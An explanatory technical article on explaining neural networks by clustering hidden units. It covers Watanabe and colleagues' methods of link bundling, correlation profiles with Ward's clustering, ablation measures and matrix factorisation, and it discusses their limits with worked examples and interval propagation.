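# Explaining Deep Networks Through Clusters of Hidden Units: Input-Output Mappings and the Limits of Visualisation

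## What does it mean to explain a network through groups of hidden units?

An artificial neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another using many small computing elements called units, which are arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input, the last holds the output, and the layers between them are hidden layers, made up of hidden units. For a given input, each hidden unit computes a single number, its activation, and passes it to the next layer. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs are close to known answers, so nobody writes the rules that turn input into output. The trained network may predict very well and still be hard to understand. One family of methods tries to explain such a network by sorting its hidden units into clusters and describing which inputs activate each cluster and which outputs change with it.

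### A small example

In *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017) trained and tested a network on statistics about 1,905 municipalities in Japan. The network takes 24 statistics about a municipality, such as its total population and its numbers of households, post offices and people who moved away. It predicts 18 others, such as the numbers of births, deaths, marriages, divorces and unemployed people. It has two hidden layers of 20 units each. They trained it on 952 municipalities and used the rest to check its predictions.

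Every unit in one layer has a link to every unit in the next, and every link carries a weight, which is a positive or negative number. To compute its activation, a hidden unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its link, adds up the products, adds a constant of its own (the bias) and passes the sum through a fixed curve:

$$o_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,o_i + \theta_j\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

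Here $o_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ in the previous layer (or the input value itself, for the first hidden layer), $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the link from $i$ to $j$, and $\theta_j$ is the bias. The curve $\sigma$ keeps every activation between 0 and 1, with a large positive sum giving a value near 1 and a large negative sum a value near 0. Training sets the weights and biases. Watanabe and colleagues also added a penalty on the total size of the weights, which pushes unnecessary ones towards zero. This affects their clusters, which depend on which links remain.

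Suppose the network predicts an unusually high number of divorces for some town. We would like to know which input values, passing through which hidden units, led to this output. The complete answer consists of 1,240 weights (24 × 20 + 20 × 20 + 20 × 18) and 58 biases, together with the formula above, but it is useless as an explanation.

### Why group the units at all?

The contribution of a single hidden unit is hard to interpret without the others. Even in the municipal network, each input reaches each output by 400 different routes (20 units in the first hidden layer times 20 in the second).

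The difficulty is worse in language models, and researchers have measured parts of it. The hidden units are usually the neurons in the feed-forward (MLP) blocks, which alternate with the parts that move information between words. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to have GPT-4 write a short explanation of each neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model. More than 1,000 of the explanations matched their neuron's actual behaviour well, with a correlation of at least 0.8, but the vast majority did not.

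One reason to look at groups is that a single neuron often reacts to several unrelated things. *NeuronScope* (2026) gives the example of a neuron in the fifth layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, that is activated by pieces of text with several clearly separate groups of meaning. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, looked for the same thing across many units. For each category of text in five datasets, they listed the 30% of GPT-2's units with the highest activations. The lists for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%. These units were components of the model's hidden state, not MLP neurons. I would treat the overlap figure with caution, since chance alone produces some overlap and a unit that is highly active on all text will appear in every list.

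Whether single neurons can be explained individually is still unsettled. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, cite newer work by Tigges and colleagues (2026), who found short descriptions of neurons in a Qwen model that predict strong activations.

Even if each neuron had a good description, a second problem would remain, because many units do the same work. Shilov's group found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, spread over six layers, that make the model favour words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". When the group ablated all six by setting their activations to zero, the probability of the model's preferred next word changed by 0.42 on average, compared with an average probability of 0.57 before ablation. Ablating any one of the six had almost no effect. Somebody who tested the 86,016 neurons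 in those layers one at a time would conclude that none of the six mattered.

So a cluster is a compromise between a single unit, which explains too little, and the whole network, which is too big to understand all at once. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) presents evidence that language models represent concepts by adding up the contributions of groups of neurons, and that the same neurons belong to several groups. A method that puts each unit into exactly one cluster, as the earliest ones did, cannot represent this overlap.

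### Direction, strength and range

Once the hidden units are clustered, a cluster's relationship to an input or an output can be described by its direction, strength and range. Direction is the sign of the relationship, meaning whether the activations rise or fall as the input rises. Strength is how much the activations change, and range is the interval of values over which they change. A method can measure one of these without the others, and people easily infer more from a result than the method measured.

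The simpler case is strength without direction. In *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks*, Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018) trained a network to recognise ten kinds of line drawing, each 20 by 20 pixels.

Watanabe and colleagues measured the strength of a cluster's effect by replacing its activations with their averages and recording how much each output changed. One cluster of pixels at the centre of the image mattered for recognising "Cross", "Ribbon" and "Face". The average cross and the average ribbon have an X at that spot, while the average face is blank there. Dark pixels at the centre presumably count in favour of a cross and against a face, but the measure squares the differences, so it is positive in both cases. They acknowledged that their method shows which pixels the network uses in combination, but not how it uses them.

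Range is harder to see, so an invented example may help. One input $x$, say population, is scaled from −1 to 1 as in the municipal network, and for simplicity the towns are spread evenly over that interval. Two hidden units depend on $x$ as follows.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | $\sigma(10(x-0.5))$ | $\sigma(10(x+0.5))$ |
| Direction | rises with $x$ | rises with $x$ |
| Correlation with $x$ | about 0.84 | about 0.84 |
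| Typical change when the average replaces $x$ | about 0.44 | about 0.44 |
| Where most of the change happens | 0.2 to 0.8 | −0.8 to −0.2 |

Unit A separates the largest towns from the rest, and unit B does the same for the smallest. Their curves are mirror images, so their direction and strength are identical. Anyone who had only those two numbers would take them for the same unit, and refining the numbers would not help to tell them apart.

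### Bundled connections

The municipal network comes from the start of this line of work. In *Interpreting deep learning from network structure*, published in the journal *Neural Networks* in 2018, Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, researchers at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, suggested that the method might open automatic driving and medical care to neural networks, because users in those fields need an explanation of each result.

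Watanabe and colleagues started from community detection, a set of techniques for finding groups in networks, such as circles of friends. Most of these techniques look for groups with many links inside and few to the outside, which fails for a layered network because units in the same layer have no links to each other. They therefore worked one layer at a time, grouping units that have similar links to the layers before and after. First they discarded every link whose weight, ignoring its sign, fell below a cut-off, and treated the remaining links as equal. They then fitted a statistical model in which all the units in a cluster share the same probabilities of having a link from each unit in the layer before and to each unit in the layer after. They assigned each unit to its most probable cluster under the fitted model. The analyst chooses the number of clusters in advance; for the municipalities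 it was five per layer.

Even with five clusters per layer, many links remain between them, so a further step merges the links. A cluster of four units and a cluster of five in the next layer have 20 possible links between them. If seven remain after the cut-off, the share is 0.35. With a threshold of 0.3, the method then draws a single line between the clusters, called a bundled connection. If only five remain, the share is 0.25 and it draws no line. The paper offers four versions of the rule. The loosest draws a line wherever at least one link remains, and the strictest keeps a line only if it is the densest available to both clusters. For the municipalities, the researchers used an intermediate version, which keeps a line if it is the densest available to either of the clusters it connects.

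The method worked well on artificial data. The researchers generated data from three separate small networks, trained one network on all of it, and recovered the three parts. When they added bundles of links between the source networks, the method still sorted the units almost correctly with up to seven bundles, but failed with eight or more.

The municipal data had no known structure to recover. One path through the drawing ran from the working-age population, the number of general households and the number of executives, through one cluster in each hidden layer, to the numbers of nuclear families, single households and elderly households. This path is plausible, but the drawing does not show whether an input raises or lowers an output, because the method first discards the signs of the weights. It shows strength only through the density of links and does not show ranges at all. Across 300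 networks trained on this data, the tidiness of the division into clusters had almost no correlation with prediction error (−0.028), whereas in most of the tests on artificial data, tidier divisions clearly went with lower error.

Watanabe and colleagues described the method's weaknesses in April 2018. One could infer a cluster's role only by tracing bundles from it to the input and output layers, and the picture changed greatly with the threshold that defined a bundle. (In the example above, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 makes a missing line appear.) The municipal data give some idea of how unstable the result can be. In the first version of the paper, Watanabe and colleagues found births, marriages and divorces in a cluster with service-industry workers, and traced the cluster to the elderly population, out-migrants and business establishments, among other inputs. In the final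 version, births, marriages and divorces share a cluster with deaths, unemployed people and workers in secondary industry, which is mostly manufacturing and construction. Between the two versions, the researchers retrained the network and changed the cut-off for links, so one cannot tell how much each change contributed to the difference.

Their next papers used numbers instead of tracing bundles, starting with the measure of strength from April 2018. A month later, Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018), in *Knowledge Discovery from Layered Neural Networks based on Non-negative Task Decomposition*, grouped units across layers and conceded that strengths do not show which range of input values results in which range of output values. In October, Watanabe (2018), in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, used correlations to add direction and arranged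 the clusters in a tree from coarse to fine. In the conclusion, Watanabe goes further and claims knowledge of "what range of input each cluster maps to what range of output", but units A and B are a reason to read that claim with care.

Since then, researchers have moved from small fully connected networks, such as the municipal one with 40 hidden units, to language models such as Llama-3.1-8B, in which Shilov and colleagues searched about 430,000 neurons across 30 layers. Other researchers now study learned features instead of neurons. These features are patterns of activation that a second network extracts from the first, and researchers sometimes draw a group of them as a single node, or supernode.

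## How is a cluster's input-output mapping computed and shown?

In the method that Watanabe published in October 2018, the analyst runs a data set through the trained network, records every unit's activation, and correlates each hidden unit with each input and each output. Units with similar correlations go into the same cluster, whichever layer they belong to, and the average of their correlations describes the cluster. The method makes no direct use of the weights and works for any network whose units produce a number for each example.

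### A profile for every unit

Take $N$ data samples, for instance $N$ municipalities. Let $X_i^{(n)}$ be the value of input $i$ in sample $n$ and $o_k^{(n)}$ the activation of hidden unit $k$ on that sample, with a bar for the average over all samples. The correlation between the input and the unit is

$$v^{\text{in}}_{ik}=\frac{\sum_n \big(X_i^{(n)}-\bar X_i\big)\big(o_k^{(n)}-\bar o_k\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_n \big(X_i^{(n)}-\bar X_i\big)^2\,\sum_n \big(o_k^{(n)}-\bar o_k\big)^2}}$$

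The numerator is positive if the activation tends to be above its average on samples where the input is above its own average, and negative if the activation tends to be below average on those samples. The denominator scales the result to lie between −1 and 1. The correlation between the unit and output $j$, written $v^{\text{out}}_{kj}$, has the same formula with the output $y_j$ in place of the input. The output $y_j$ is the network's prediction, not the correct answer, so the correlations describe the network even where it is wrong.

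Because of the rescaling, the size of a correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, not how much either one changes. A unit whose activation only moves between 0.50 and 0.51 can have a correlation of 1 with population, just like a unit whose activation moves between 0 and 1. If a unit's activation never changes, its correlations are undefined because the denominator is zero.

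A unit's profile lists its correlations with all the inputs, followed by its correlations with all the outputs. In the municipal network, it would hold 24 + 18 = 42 numbers. Profiles have the same length and order in every layer, so one can compare a unit next to the inputs with a unit next to the outputs. The earlier grouping by links did not allow this comparison, because units in different layers link to different neighbours.

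### Units with opposite signs

Suppose a network has one input, one output and three hidden units with these profiles:

| | Correlation with the input | Correlation with the output |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Unit 2 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Unit 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Unit 1 rises with the input, and the output tends to be high when unit 1 is high. Unit 2 falls as the input rises, and the output tends to be high when unit 2 is low. In both cases a high input goes with a high output, so Watanabe treats two units as having the same role if their profiles are identical or exact opposites.

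Counting opposite profiles as equal has a good mathematical reason for units with the curve $\sigma$. Since $\sigma(-s)=1-\sigma(s)$, reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights and bias turns its activation $o$ into $1-o$. Also reversing the signs of its outgoing weights and adjusting the biases in the next layer leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. Whether training produces a unit or its mirror image depends on the random starting weights and does not affect what the network computes. Many later networks instead use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which is zero for every negative sum. A ReLU unit has no such mirror image, so counting opposite profiles as equal is only a convention for those networks.

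Before clustering, the method flips the signs of some profiles so that similar units also have similar numbers. It compares profiles by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two profiles that point in the same direction, −1 for opposite ones and 0 for profiles at right angles:

$$\cos(v_a,v_b)=\frac{v_a\cdot v_b}{\|v_a\|\,\|v_b\|}$$

The procedure draws a unit at random and adds up its similarities with all the other units. If the sum is negative, the procedure flips every sign in that unit's profile. Each flip raises the total similarity over all pairs, because it reverses the sign of the terms that involve this unit and doesn't change the others. Watanabe repeated the draw 5,000 times in each experiment.

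In the example, the similarity is −0.99 between units 1 and 2, 0.76 between units 1 and 3, and −0.83 between units 2 and 3. If the procedure draws unit 2 first, the sum is −1.83, so that unit's profile flips to (0.8, 0.9). All three similarities are then positive, so no profile flips again.

If it draws unit 1 first, the sum for unit 1 is −0.99 + 0.76 = −0.23, so unit 1 flips, although it looked like the natural reference point. Units 1 and 2 now agree, and unit 3 disagrees with both, so unit 3 flips on its next turn. The final profiles are (−0.9, −0.8), (−0.8, −0.9) and (−0.1, −0.7), which is the earlier result with every sign reversed. If unit 3 comes first, its sum is −0.07, so it flips too, and the final signs depend on which of the other two comes next.

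A sign in the finished picture therefore has meaning only relative to the other signs in the same profile. Both (0.9, 0.8) and (−0.9, −0.8) mean that a high input goes with a high output, while (0.9, −0.8) means that a high input goes with a low output. If a drawing shows a positive correlation between a cluster and an output, the cluster's units are not necessarily more active when that output is high, because the procedure may have flipped the signs for any of them.

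Comparing signs between clusters is also risky. Two clusters whose profiles are almost at right angles have similarities near zero, so the order of the random draws can determine whether their signs match.

### Merging the units into a tree

The next step is Ward's method, a general clustering technique from 1963. At the start, every unit is a cluster of its own. The method then works out what it would cost to merge each possible pair of clusters, merges the cheapest pair, and repeats this until one cluster is left. For clusters $A$ and $B$ with $|A|$ and $|B|$ units, and with centroids $\bar v_A$ and $\bar v_B$ (the averages of their profiles), the cost is

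$$\Delta(A,B)=\frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\;\big\|\bar v_A-\bar v_B\big\|^2$$

This is the amount by which the merger raises the total squared distance between the units and the centroids of their clusters. The fraction in front depends only on the sizes of the two clusters. It is 0.5 for two single units and 5 for two clusters of ten, so merging the two larger clusters raises the total ten times as much as merging two single units the same distance apart. Ward's method therefore tends to merge small clusters early and keep large ones separate.

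With unit 2 flipped to (0.8, 0.9), the three possible first mergers cost:

| Merger | Squared distance | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Units 1 and 2 | 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Units 2 and 3 | 0.7² + 0.2² = 0.53 | 0.265 |
| Units 1 and 3 | 0.8² + 0.1² = 0.65 | 0.325 |

Units 1 and 2 merge first, and their centroid is (0.85, 0.85). Adding unit 3 costs

$$\frac{2\times 1}{2+1}\,\big(0.75^2+0.15^2\big)=\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.585=0.39$$

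and the centroid of all three is (0.6, 0.8).

Watanabe reads the centroid as the representative mapping of the cluster. This works well for units 1 and 2, since 0.85 is close to all four of their numbers. It works less well for the cluster of three. Two of its units follow the input closely and the third hardly at all, but the centroid's correlation of 0.6 with the input suggests a moderate response, which none of them has. The jump in cost from 0.01 to 0.39 is a sign of this problem, but a reader who looks only at the centroid won't see it.

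Without sign alignment, the tree would be quite different. Merging units 1 and 2 would cost 2.89, so units 1 and 3 would merge first, and adding unit 2 would then cost 2.94. The opposite profiles would cancel, giving a final centroid of about (0.07, 0.2), which would make the cluster look almost unrelated to both the input and the output. The mergers cost 3.27 in total without alignment and 0.40 with it.

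Watanabe found the same effect in both experiments, where the tree was lower after alignment. This confirms that the procedure works as intended, but it is weak evidence that the clusters are meaningful, because any procedure that makes profiles more alike will lower the tree.

A network with $K$ hidden units needs $K-1$ mergers, and the resulting tree contains a clustering for every number of clusters from $K$ down to one. Each finer clustering divides the clusters of the coarser one, so an analyst can start with three or four clusters and split the interesting ones. With the group's earlier methods, the analyst had to fix the number of clusters beforehand, and changing it could rearrange all the clusters.

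### Handwritten digits

Watanabe's first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. After trimming the margins, Watanabe reduced the images to 14 by 14 pixels and trained a network on 500 of them for each digit. The network has 196 inputs and ten outputs, one per digit, and uses the same curve $\sigma$ and the same kind of penalty on weights as the municipal network. Each hidden unit's profile holds 206 numbers. (Watanabe drew the hidden layers but did not give their sizes in the text.)

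The tree contains every resolution, but for readability Watanabe showed only three, with 4, 8 and 16 clusters. One drawing shows the network and its clusters at each resolution, including only links whose weight has an absolute value of at least 0.6. This cut-off affects only the drawing, whereas the cut-off in the older method also affected the clusters. A second set of drawings shows the centroids. The first 196 numbers of a centroid correspond to pixels, so they form an image of the cluster's relationship to the input. The other ten give its correlations with the digits. Watanabe described the clusters at the coarsest resolution as follows.

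| Cluster | Relationship to the pixels | Correlation with the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black pixels in the shape of a 6, white pixels in the shape of a 7 | Positive for 6, negative for 7 |
| 2 | Negative in the shape of a 9, positive elsewhere | Positive for 2 and 6, negative for 0, 4 and 9 |
| 3 | Positive for black pixels on the left | Positive for 0, 4 and 6, negative for 3 and 7 |
| 4 | A region in the shape of a 0 | Larger for 0 than for the other digits |

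Cluster 3 is the easiest to interpret. People write the digits 0, 4 and 6 with ink on the left side, and 3 and 7 mostly without it. At the next level, cluster 2 divides into three clusters. One also correlates strongly with the lower part of the image and is mainly associated with the digits 5 and 6. Another is mainly associated with the digit 2, and the last correlates negatively with 4 and 9.

When Watanabe split the cluster for the digit 2 again, one half was almost the same as the whole, and the other had correlations below 0.2 with every digit. At a correlation of 0.2, a straight line through the data accounts for only 4% of the variation, so the split mainly separated out units that were weakly related to the outputs.

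These pictures show less about the network than they appear to. A hidden unit might recognise sixes from a handful of pixels and ignore all the others. Its activation would still correlate with every pixel along the shape of a 6, including the ones it ignores, because images of a 6 have ink there. A picture of a 6 in the centroid therefore shows that the cluster's activation correlates with sixes, but not which pixels the network uses to recognise them.

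### Vegetable prices

For the second experiment, Watanabe used the Japanese consumer price index for food from January 1970 to January 2018. The network receives the index values of taro, radish and carrot for the past 36 months (108 numbers) and predicts the three values for the current month, so a profile has 111 numbers. Watanabe trained the network on 270 samples, about half of the 541 months that have enough history, and showed the tree at 3, 6 and 12 clusters.

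The three coarsest clusters have similar relationships to the outputs, with the highest correlation for carrot, then taro, then radish. They differ in their inputs:

- Cluster 1 is seasonal. Its correlations are highest with prices one month earlier and one, two and three years earlier.
- Cluster 2 shows little seasonal pattern and has similar correlations with nearly all the months, except for recent radish prices.
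- Cluster 3 is also seasonal but with a different timing, since its correlations peak at 8, 20 and 32 months. None of them reaches 0.3.

Dividing the clusters more finely separates the vegetables. Part of cluster 1 is associated mainly with taro, and correlates most with taro prices one month and one, two and three years earlier. Part of cluster 3 is associated mainly with radish. It correlates positively with prices about 6, 18 and 30 months earlier and negatively with prices one month and one, two and three years earlier, so it follows the opposite season. Another part correlates positively with the predictions for taro and carrot and negatively with the one for radish. The group's earlier measures could not have shown this contrast, because they don't distinguish positive from negative relationships.

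The peaks are twelve months apart in every case, which is reassuring because vegetable prices depend on the season. But correlations between the inputs could produce this pattern even if the network didn't use all of them. If taro is expensive every spring, its price twelve months ago resembles its price 24 and 36 months ago, so a unit that uses only the price from twelve months ago will correlate with all three. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.9 and a unit copies one of them, its correlation with the other is also 0.9.

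The correlations also summarise each relationship by a straight line. In their April 2018 paper on the same price data, Watanabe and colleagues compared a neural network with a linear model, which predicts prices by adding up past prices with fixed coefficients. The network had the lower error for every length of price history they tried, including the 29 months at which the linear model did best. The network was presumably using nonlinear relationships, which a profile of correlations can miss. This does not settle whether a profile could still support Watanabe's claim about ranges.

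In both experiments, Watanabe evaluated the results by looking at the drawings and describing them. Watanabe acknowledged this and argued that nobody can compare such methods quantitatively while interpretability has no mathematical definition. The cost of a merger can be computed precisely, but no calculation shows that Ward's cost is the right one for explaining a network. Watanabe held much the same view six years later. In a short Japanese retrospective, *深層学習モデルを説明するための技術開発*, 渡邊 (2024) wrote that a different definition of the units' features, or a different clustering technique, leads to different modules, and that researchers still do not agree on what would count as having interpreted a model.

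### The two earlier measures

The group's two previous papers measured strength by taking information away. In April 2018, Watanabe and colleagues replaced one input by its average over the training data and recorded how much the activations in a cluster changed. If $o_k^{(n)}$ is the original activation of unit $k$ on sample $n$, and $z_k^{(n)}$ is its activation after the replacement, the effect of input $i$ on cluster $c$ is

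$$e^{\text{in}}_{ic}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k\in c}\sum_{n}\big(o_k^{(n)}-z_k^{(n)}\big)^2}$$

The effect of the cluster on output $j$ compares the original output $y_j^{(n)}$ with the output $z_j^{(n)}$ that results when averages replace the activations of all its units at once:

$$e^{\text{out}}_{cj}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\big(y_j^{(n)}-z_j^{(n)}\big)^2}$$

The formula for inputs adds up the changes over the units without dividing by the number of units. A cluster of four identical units therefore scores twice as high as any one of them, so scores are not directly comparable between clusters of different sizes.

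They first tested the measure, as they had tested the grouping by links, on artificial data from three separate networks, each with two hidden layers and 15 units in every layer. They asked for three clusters per layer. As expected, each cluster was related only to the inputs and outputs of one of the three source networks. A useful measure must pass this test, but the test is easy because the source networks have nothing in common and the researchers supplied the correct number of clusters.

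On the price data, the effects were concentrated on a few inputs. Each predicted price depended mainly on the price of the same vegetable one month before. The taro prediction also depended on the price a year before, and the radish prediction on taro prices. The October 2018 clusters suggest a longer list of inputs. The comparison proves little because the two papers used different clusters and separately trained networks, but one would expect a longer list if correlations also pick up inputs that the network ignores.

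Squaring the changes removes their sign, as the example of the cross and the face showed. This was a loss, because the clustering in the same paper did distinguish positive links from negative ones.

Watanabe and colleagues also noticed that several clusters in the same layer often used similar inputs or affected similar outputs, which made it hard to give each a distinct role. They had formed the clusters from the pattern of links and only then calculated the effects. They proposed reversing the order by measuring each unit's effects first and then grouping units with similar effects.

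Watanabe and colleagues carried this out a month later. They measured the effects of each unit separately and rescaled the input effects and the output effects so that both run from 0 to 1 over all the hidden units. They then put the results into a table $V$ with one row per hidden unit and one column per input or output. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates this table by the product of two smaller ones:

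$$V\approx TU,\qquad v_{kl}\approx\sum_{c} t_{kc}\,u_{cl},\qquad t_{kc}\ge 0,\;u_{cl}\ge 0$$

Each row of $U$ is a "task", a typical combination of inputs and outputs. Each row of $T$ lists how much one unit contributes to each task. The algorithm fills $T$ and $U$ with random numbers, then repeatedly adjusts them to bring their product closer to $V$. It finds a good approximation, but not necessarily the best one, and a different random start may give different tasks.

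This approach has an advantage over a tree because a unit can have a large weight for two tasks at once. The journal version, *Knowledge Discovery from Layered Neural Networks Based on Non-negative Task Matrix Decomposition* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2020), therefore describes each hidden unit's role by its contribution to each task.

In the test with three source networks, the factorisation recovered the three tasks and grouped units with similar functions even when they were in different layers. On the price data, it found one task that predicts taro and radish prices mainly from taro prices one month and one year earlier, and another that predicts radish and carrot prices from carrot prices 1, 21 and 36 months earlier. The analyst had to choose the number of tasks, and the paper gives no statistical criterion for that choice.

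The missing signs are more serious here than in April, because they now affect the clustering as well. Suppose two units rise equally strongly with the input, but one pushes the output up and the other pushes it down by the same amount. Their rows in $V$ are identical, so the factorisation gives them the same role. Correlations would distinguish them, with profiles such as (0.9, 0.8) and (0.9, −0.8). Merging these would add 1.28 to the within-cluster sum of squares, more than three times the largest increase in the earlier example.

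For the October paper, Watanabe applied the factorisation to the same two trained networks as the new method, with 16 clusters for the digits and 12 for the prices, and kept the best of 10,000 runs. Watanabe concluded from the drawings that the factorisation captured less detail because it ignores signs. The point about signs is fair, but unlike the correlations, the older measures have the advantage of coming from interventions in the network.

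### Is a correlation an effect?

The October paper defines the "effect" of an input on a unit, and of a unit on an output, as the correlation between the two. In ordinary language, an effect is something that would be absent without its cause. A very small network shows how much a correlation can differ from an effect in this ordinary sense.

Let the inputs $x$ and $z$ be independent, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. Three hidden units, which are linear for simplicity, feed a single output $y$. Units P and Q each have an outgoing weight of 1, and unit R has an outgoing weight of 0. The output is then $y=(x+z)+(-x)=z$.

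| | Activation | Outgoing weight | Correlation with the output | Typical change in the output when the average replaces the activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit P | $x+z$ | 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Unit Q | $-x$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit R | $z$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Unit R copies the input $z$ but has no outgoing connections, so ablating it does not change the output $y$. It correlates perfectly with $z$, and with $y$ only because both depend on $z$. Its profile would wrongly suggest that $z$ reaches $y$ through unit R.

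Unit Q is the opposite case. It removes the $x$ that unit P lets through, and its correlation with the output is exactly zero. Yet ablating Q by replacing its activation with its average of 0 changes the output to $x+z$, which is wrong for every sample.

An exact copy of unit R is unlikely to survive in Watanabe's networks. A unit without outgoing links receives no error signal during training, so the penalty on weights shrinks its incoming links until its activation is constant. A similar unit with a weak outgoing link is harder to rule out. If R had an outgoing weight of 0.01, its correlation with the output would still be 1, but ablating it would change the output by only 0.01.

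One of the smaller price clusters in the paper had correlations below 0.2 with all three outputs, and Watanabe inferred that it "does not significantly affect the prediction result". That may be true, but as the case of unit Q shows, it does not follow from low correlations. The measure from April 2018 could have settled the question by replacing the activations in that cluster with their averages and checking whether the predictions change.

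The May 2018 measure ablates units one at a time, so it can underestimate the importance of each unit when several have the same function, as the six "an" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B do. The April version ablates a whole cluster at once, which avoids this problem if all the duplicates are in the same cluster.

For a small network, one can compute both kinds of measure, taking the sign from the correlation and the strength from the ablation. The correlations need only one pass of the data through the network, but ablating every unit separately needs a further pass for each unit. That is 40 further passes for the municipal network and about 430,000 for the neurons that Shilov and colleagues searched.

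## Does the mapping show which input range leads to which output range?

A profile cannot show which input range leads to which output range if "range" means an interval of values. It consists of correlations, and adding a constant to an input doesn't change its correlations. For example, suppose a unit begins to respond at a population of 10,000. Adding a million to every population in the data and adjusting the unit's bias to match would move that threshold to 1,010,000 but leave the profile unchanged, so the range cannot be calculated from the profile alone.

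The digit experiment fits Watanabe's claim if "range" is read generously as a set of inputs, such as the pixels on the left of an image, because a profile lists the pixels and digits with which a cluster correlates. But the group's May 2018 paper used the word to refer to values. In the October abstract, Watanabe claims only to show whether a cluster correlates positively or negatively with each input and output, and the findings on digits and vegetable prices are all of this more limited kind.

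### Two units for two halves of the input

Let an input $x$ take the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and let two ReLU units respond to opposite halves of it. (They share only their letters with the sigmoid units A and B of the earlier example.)

$$A=\max(x,0),\qquad B=\max(-x,0)$$

| $x$ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| $B$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
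| $A-B$ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| $A+B$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the first example, the network's output is $A-B$, which equals $x$. A has variance 0.64, $x$ has variance 2 and their covariance is 1, so their correlation is $1/\sqrt{0.64\times 2}=0.884$. Since the output equals the input, A correlates equally with both, and its profile is (0.884, 0.884). By symmetry, B has the profile (−0.884, −0.884).

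These profiles are exact opposites. Sign alignment flips one, and Ward's method then merges the two units without increasing the within-cluster sum of squares. Yet no input activates both units. Setting A to zero makes the output wrong only for positive inputs, and setting B to zero does so only for negative inputs. The centroid, (0.884, 0.884), correctly shows that a high input goes with a high output, but not that each unit handles half of the inputs.

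The sigmoid units in Watanabe's networks can cause the same problem. Suppose one unit switches on above 0.5, another switches on below −0.5, and the output is their difference. Their profiles are exact opposites too, although a unit that was on whenever the first was off would switch on below 0.5, not below −0.5.

The result is worse if the output is $A+B$, which equals the absolute value of $x$. Each unit's correlation with the output is now 0.468, so the profiles are (0.884, 0.468) and (−0.884, 0.468). Their cosine similarity is −0.56, so sign alignment flips one of them, and the output correlations cancel when the two units merge. The resulting centroid, (0.884, 0), describes a cluster that follows the input closely and has no relation to the output, even though its two units completely determine the output.

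The penalty for the merger is 0.44. An analyst who looked at a finer resolution would still see two separate units, but neither unit's profile would show that A is zero for every negative input. Adding the averages and standard deviations to the profile would give only the best-fitting straight line, $A\approx 0.6+0.5x$. At $x=-2$ this line predicts an activation of −0.4, but a ReLU unit's activation is never negative.

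### Propagating intervals through the network

To find which values a unit can take, one can start with an interval for each input and calculate lower and upper bounds on every unit's activation, layer by layer. If $x$ lies between −2 and 2, A and B each lie in [0, 2]. Adding the lower ends and the upper ends gives [0, 4] for $A+B$, but the true range is [0, 2]. The calculated upper end is too high because the calculation allows A and B to reach 2 together, whereas A reaches 2 only at $x=2$ and B only at $x=-2$.

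Splitting the input at zero removes the error. For $x$ between −2 and 0, A is zero and B lies in [0, 2], so the sum lies in [0, 2]. For $x$ between 0 and 2, B is zero and A lies in [0, 2], which gives the same range for the sum.

Unlike correlations, interval propagation guarantees that the output lies within the calculated interval for every real number in the input interval, including those that never occur in the data. The calculated interval may be wider than the actual output range. The calculation also gives bounds for every hidden unit, so an analyst can list the bounds for all units in a cluster, even if they are in different layers.

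A single propagation takes only about twice the computation of an ordinary pass through the network. Splitting the input intervals takes much more, because halving every interval gives $2^d$ combinations for $d$ inputs. That is about 17 million for the 24 inputs of the municipal network and about $10^{59}$ for the 196 pixels in Watanabe's digit experiment.

Without splitting, the bounds get looser with depth. Suppose a second hidden layer has the units $C=\max(A+B-1,0)$ and $D=\max(1-A-B,0)$, and the output is $C+D$. Since $A+B$ lies between 0 and 2, the output lies between 0 and 1. Interval propagation puts $C$ in [0, 3] and $D$ in [0, 1], so it gives [0, 4] for the output. The interval was twice as wide as the true range after one hidden layer, and is four times as wide after two.

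Working backwards from the output as well as forwards from the input can tighten the bounds. *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (Thrun, 1995) uses this idea, called validity interval analysis, to prove rules about networks. To prove a rule, the procedure assumes that the rule's conclusion is false and narrows the intervals of all the units until they contradict each other or stop changing. It tightens each bound by linear programming, a standard way to find the highest or lowest value of a sum under linear constraints.

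In the example, the procedure can prove without any splitting that $A+B$ never reaches 2.1. If it did, A and B would both have to be at least 0.1, since neither can exceed 2. But A is at least 0.1 only if $x$ is at least 0.1, and B only if $x$ is at most −0.1, and no number satisfies both conditions.

Thrun tested the method on a network with five hidden units that had learned how the position of a robot arm depends on the angles of its five joints. The rules give the angles that keep the arm from hitting the table. Under one rule, the arm is safe if the second joint is at no more than 90.5 degrees and the third at no more than 27.3, whatever the angles of the other joints. This rule covers 17.1% of all possible configurations.

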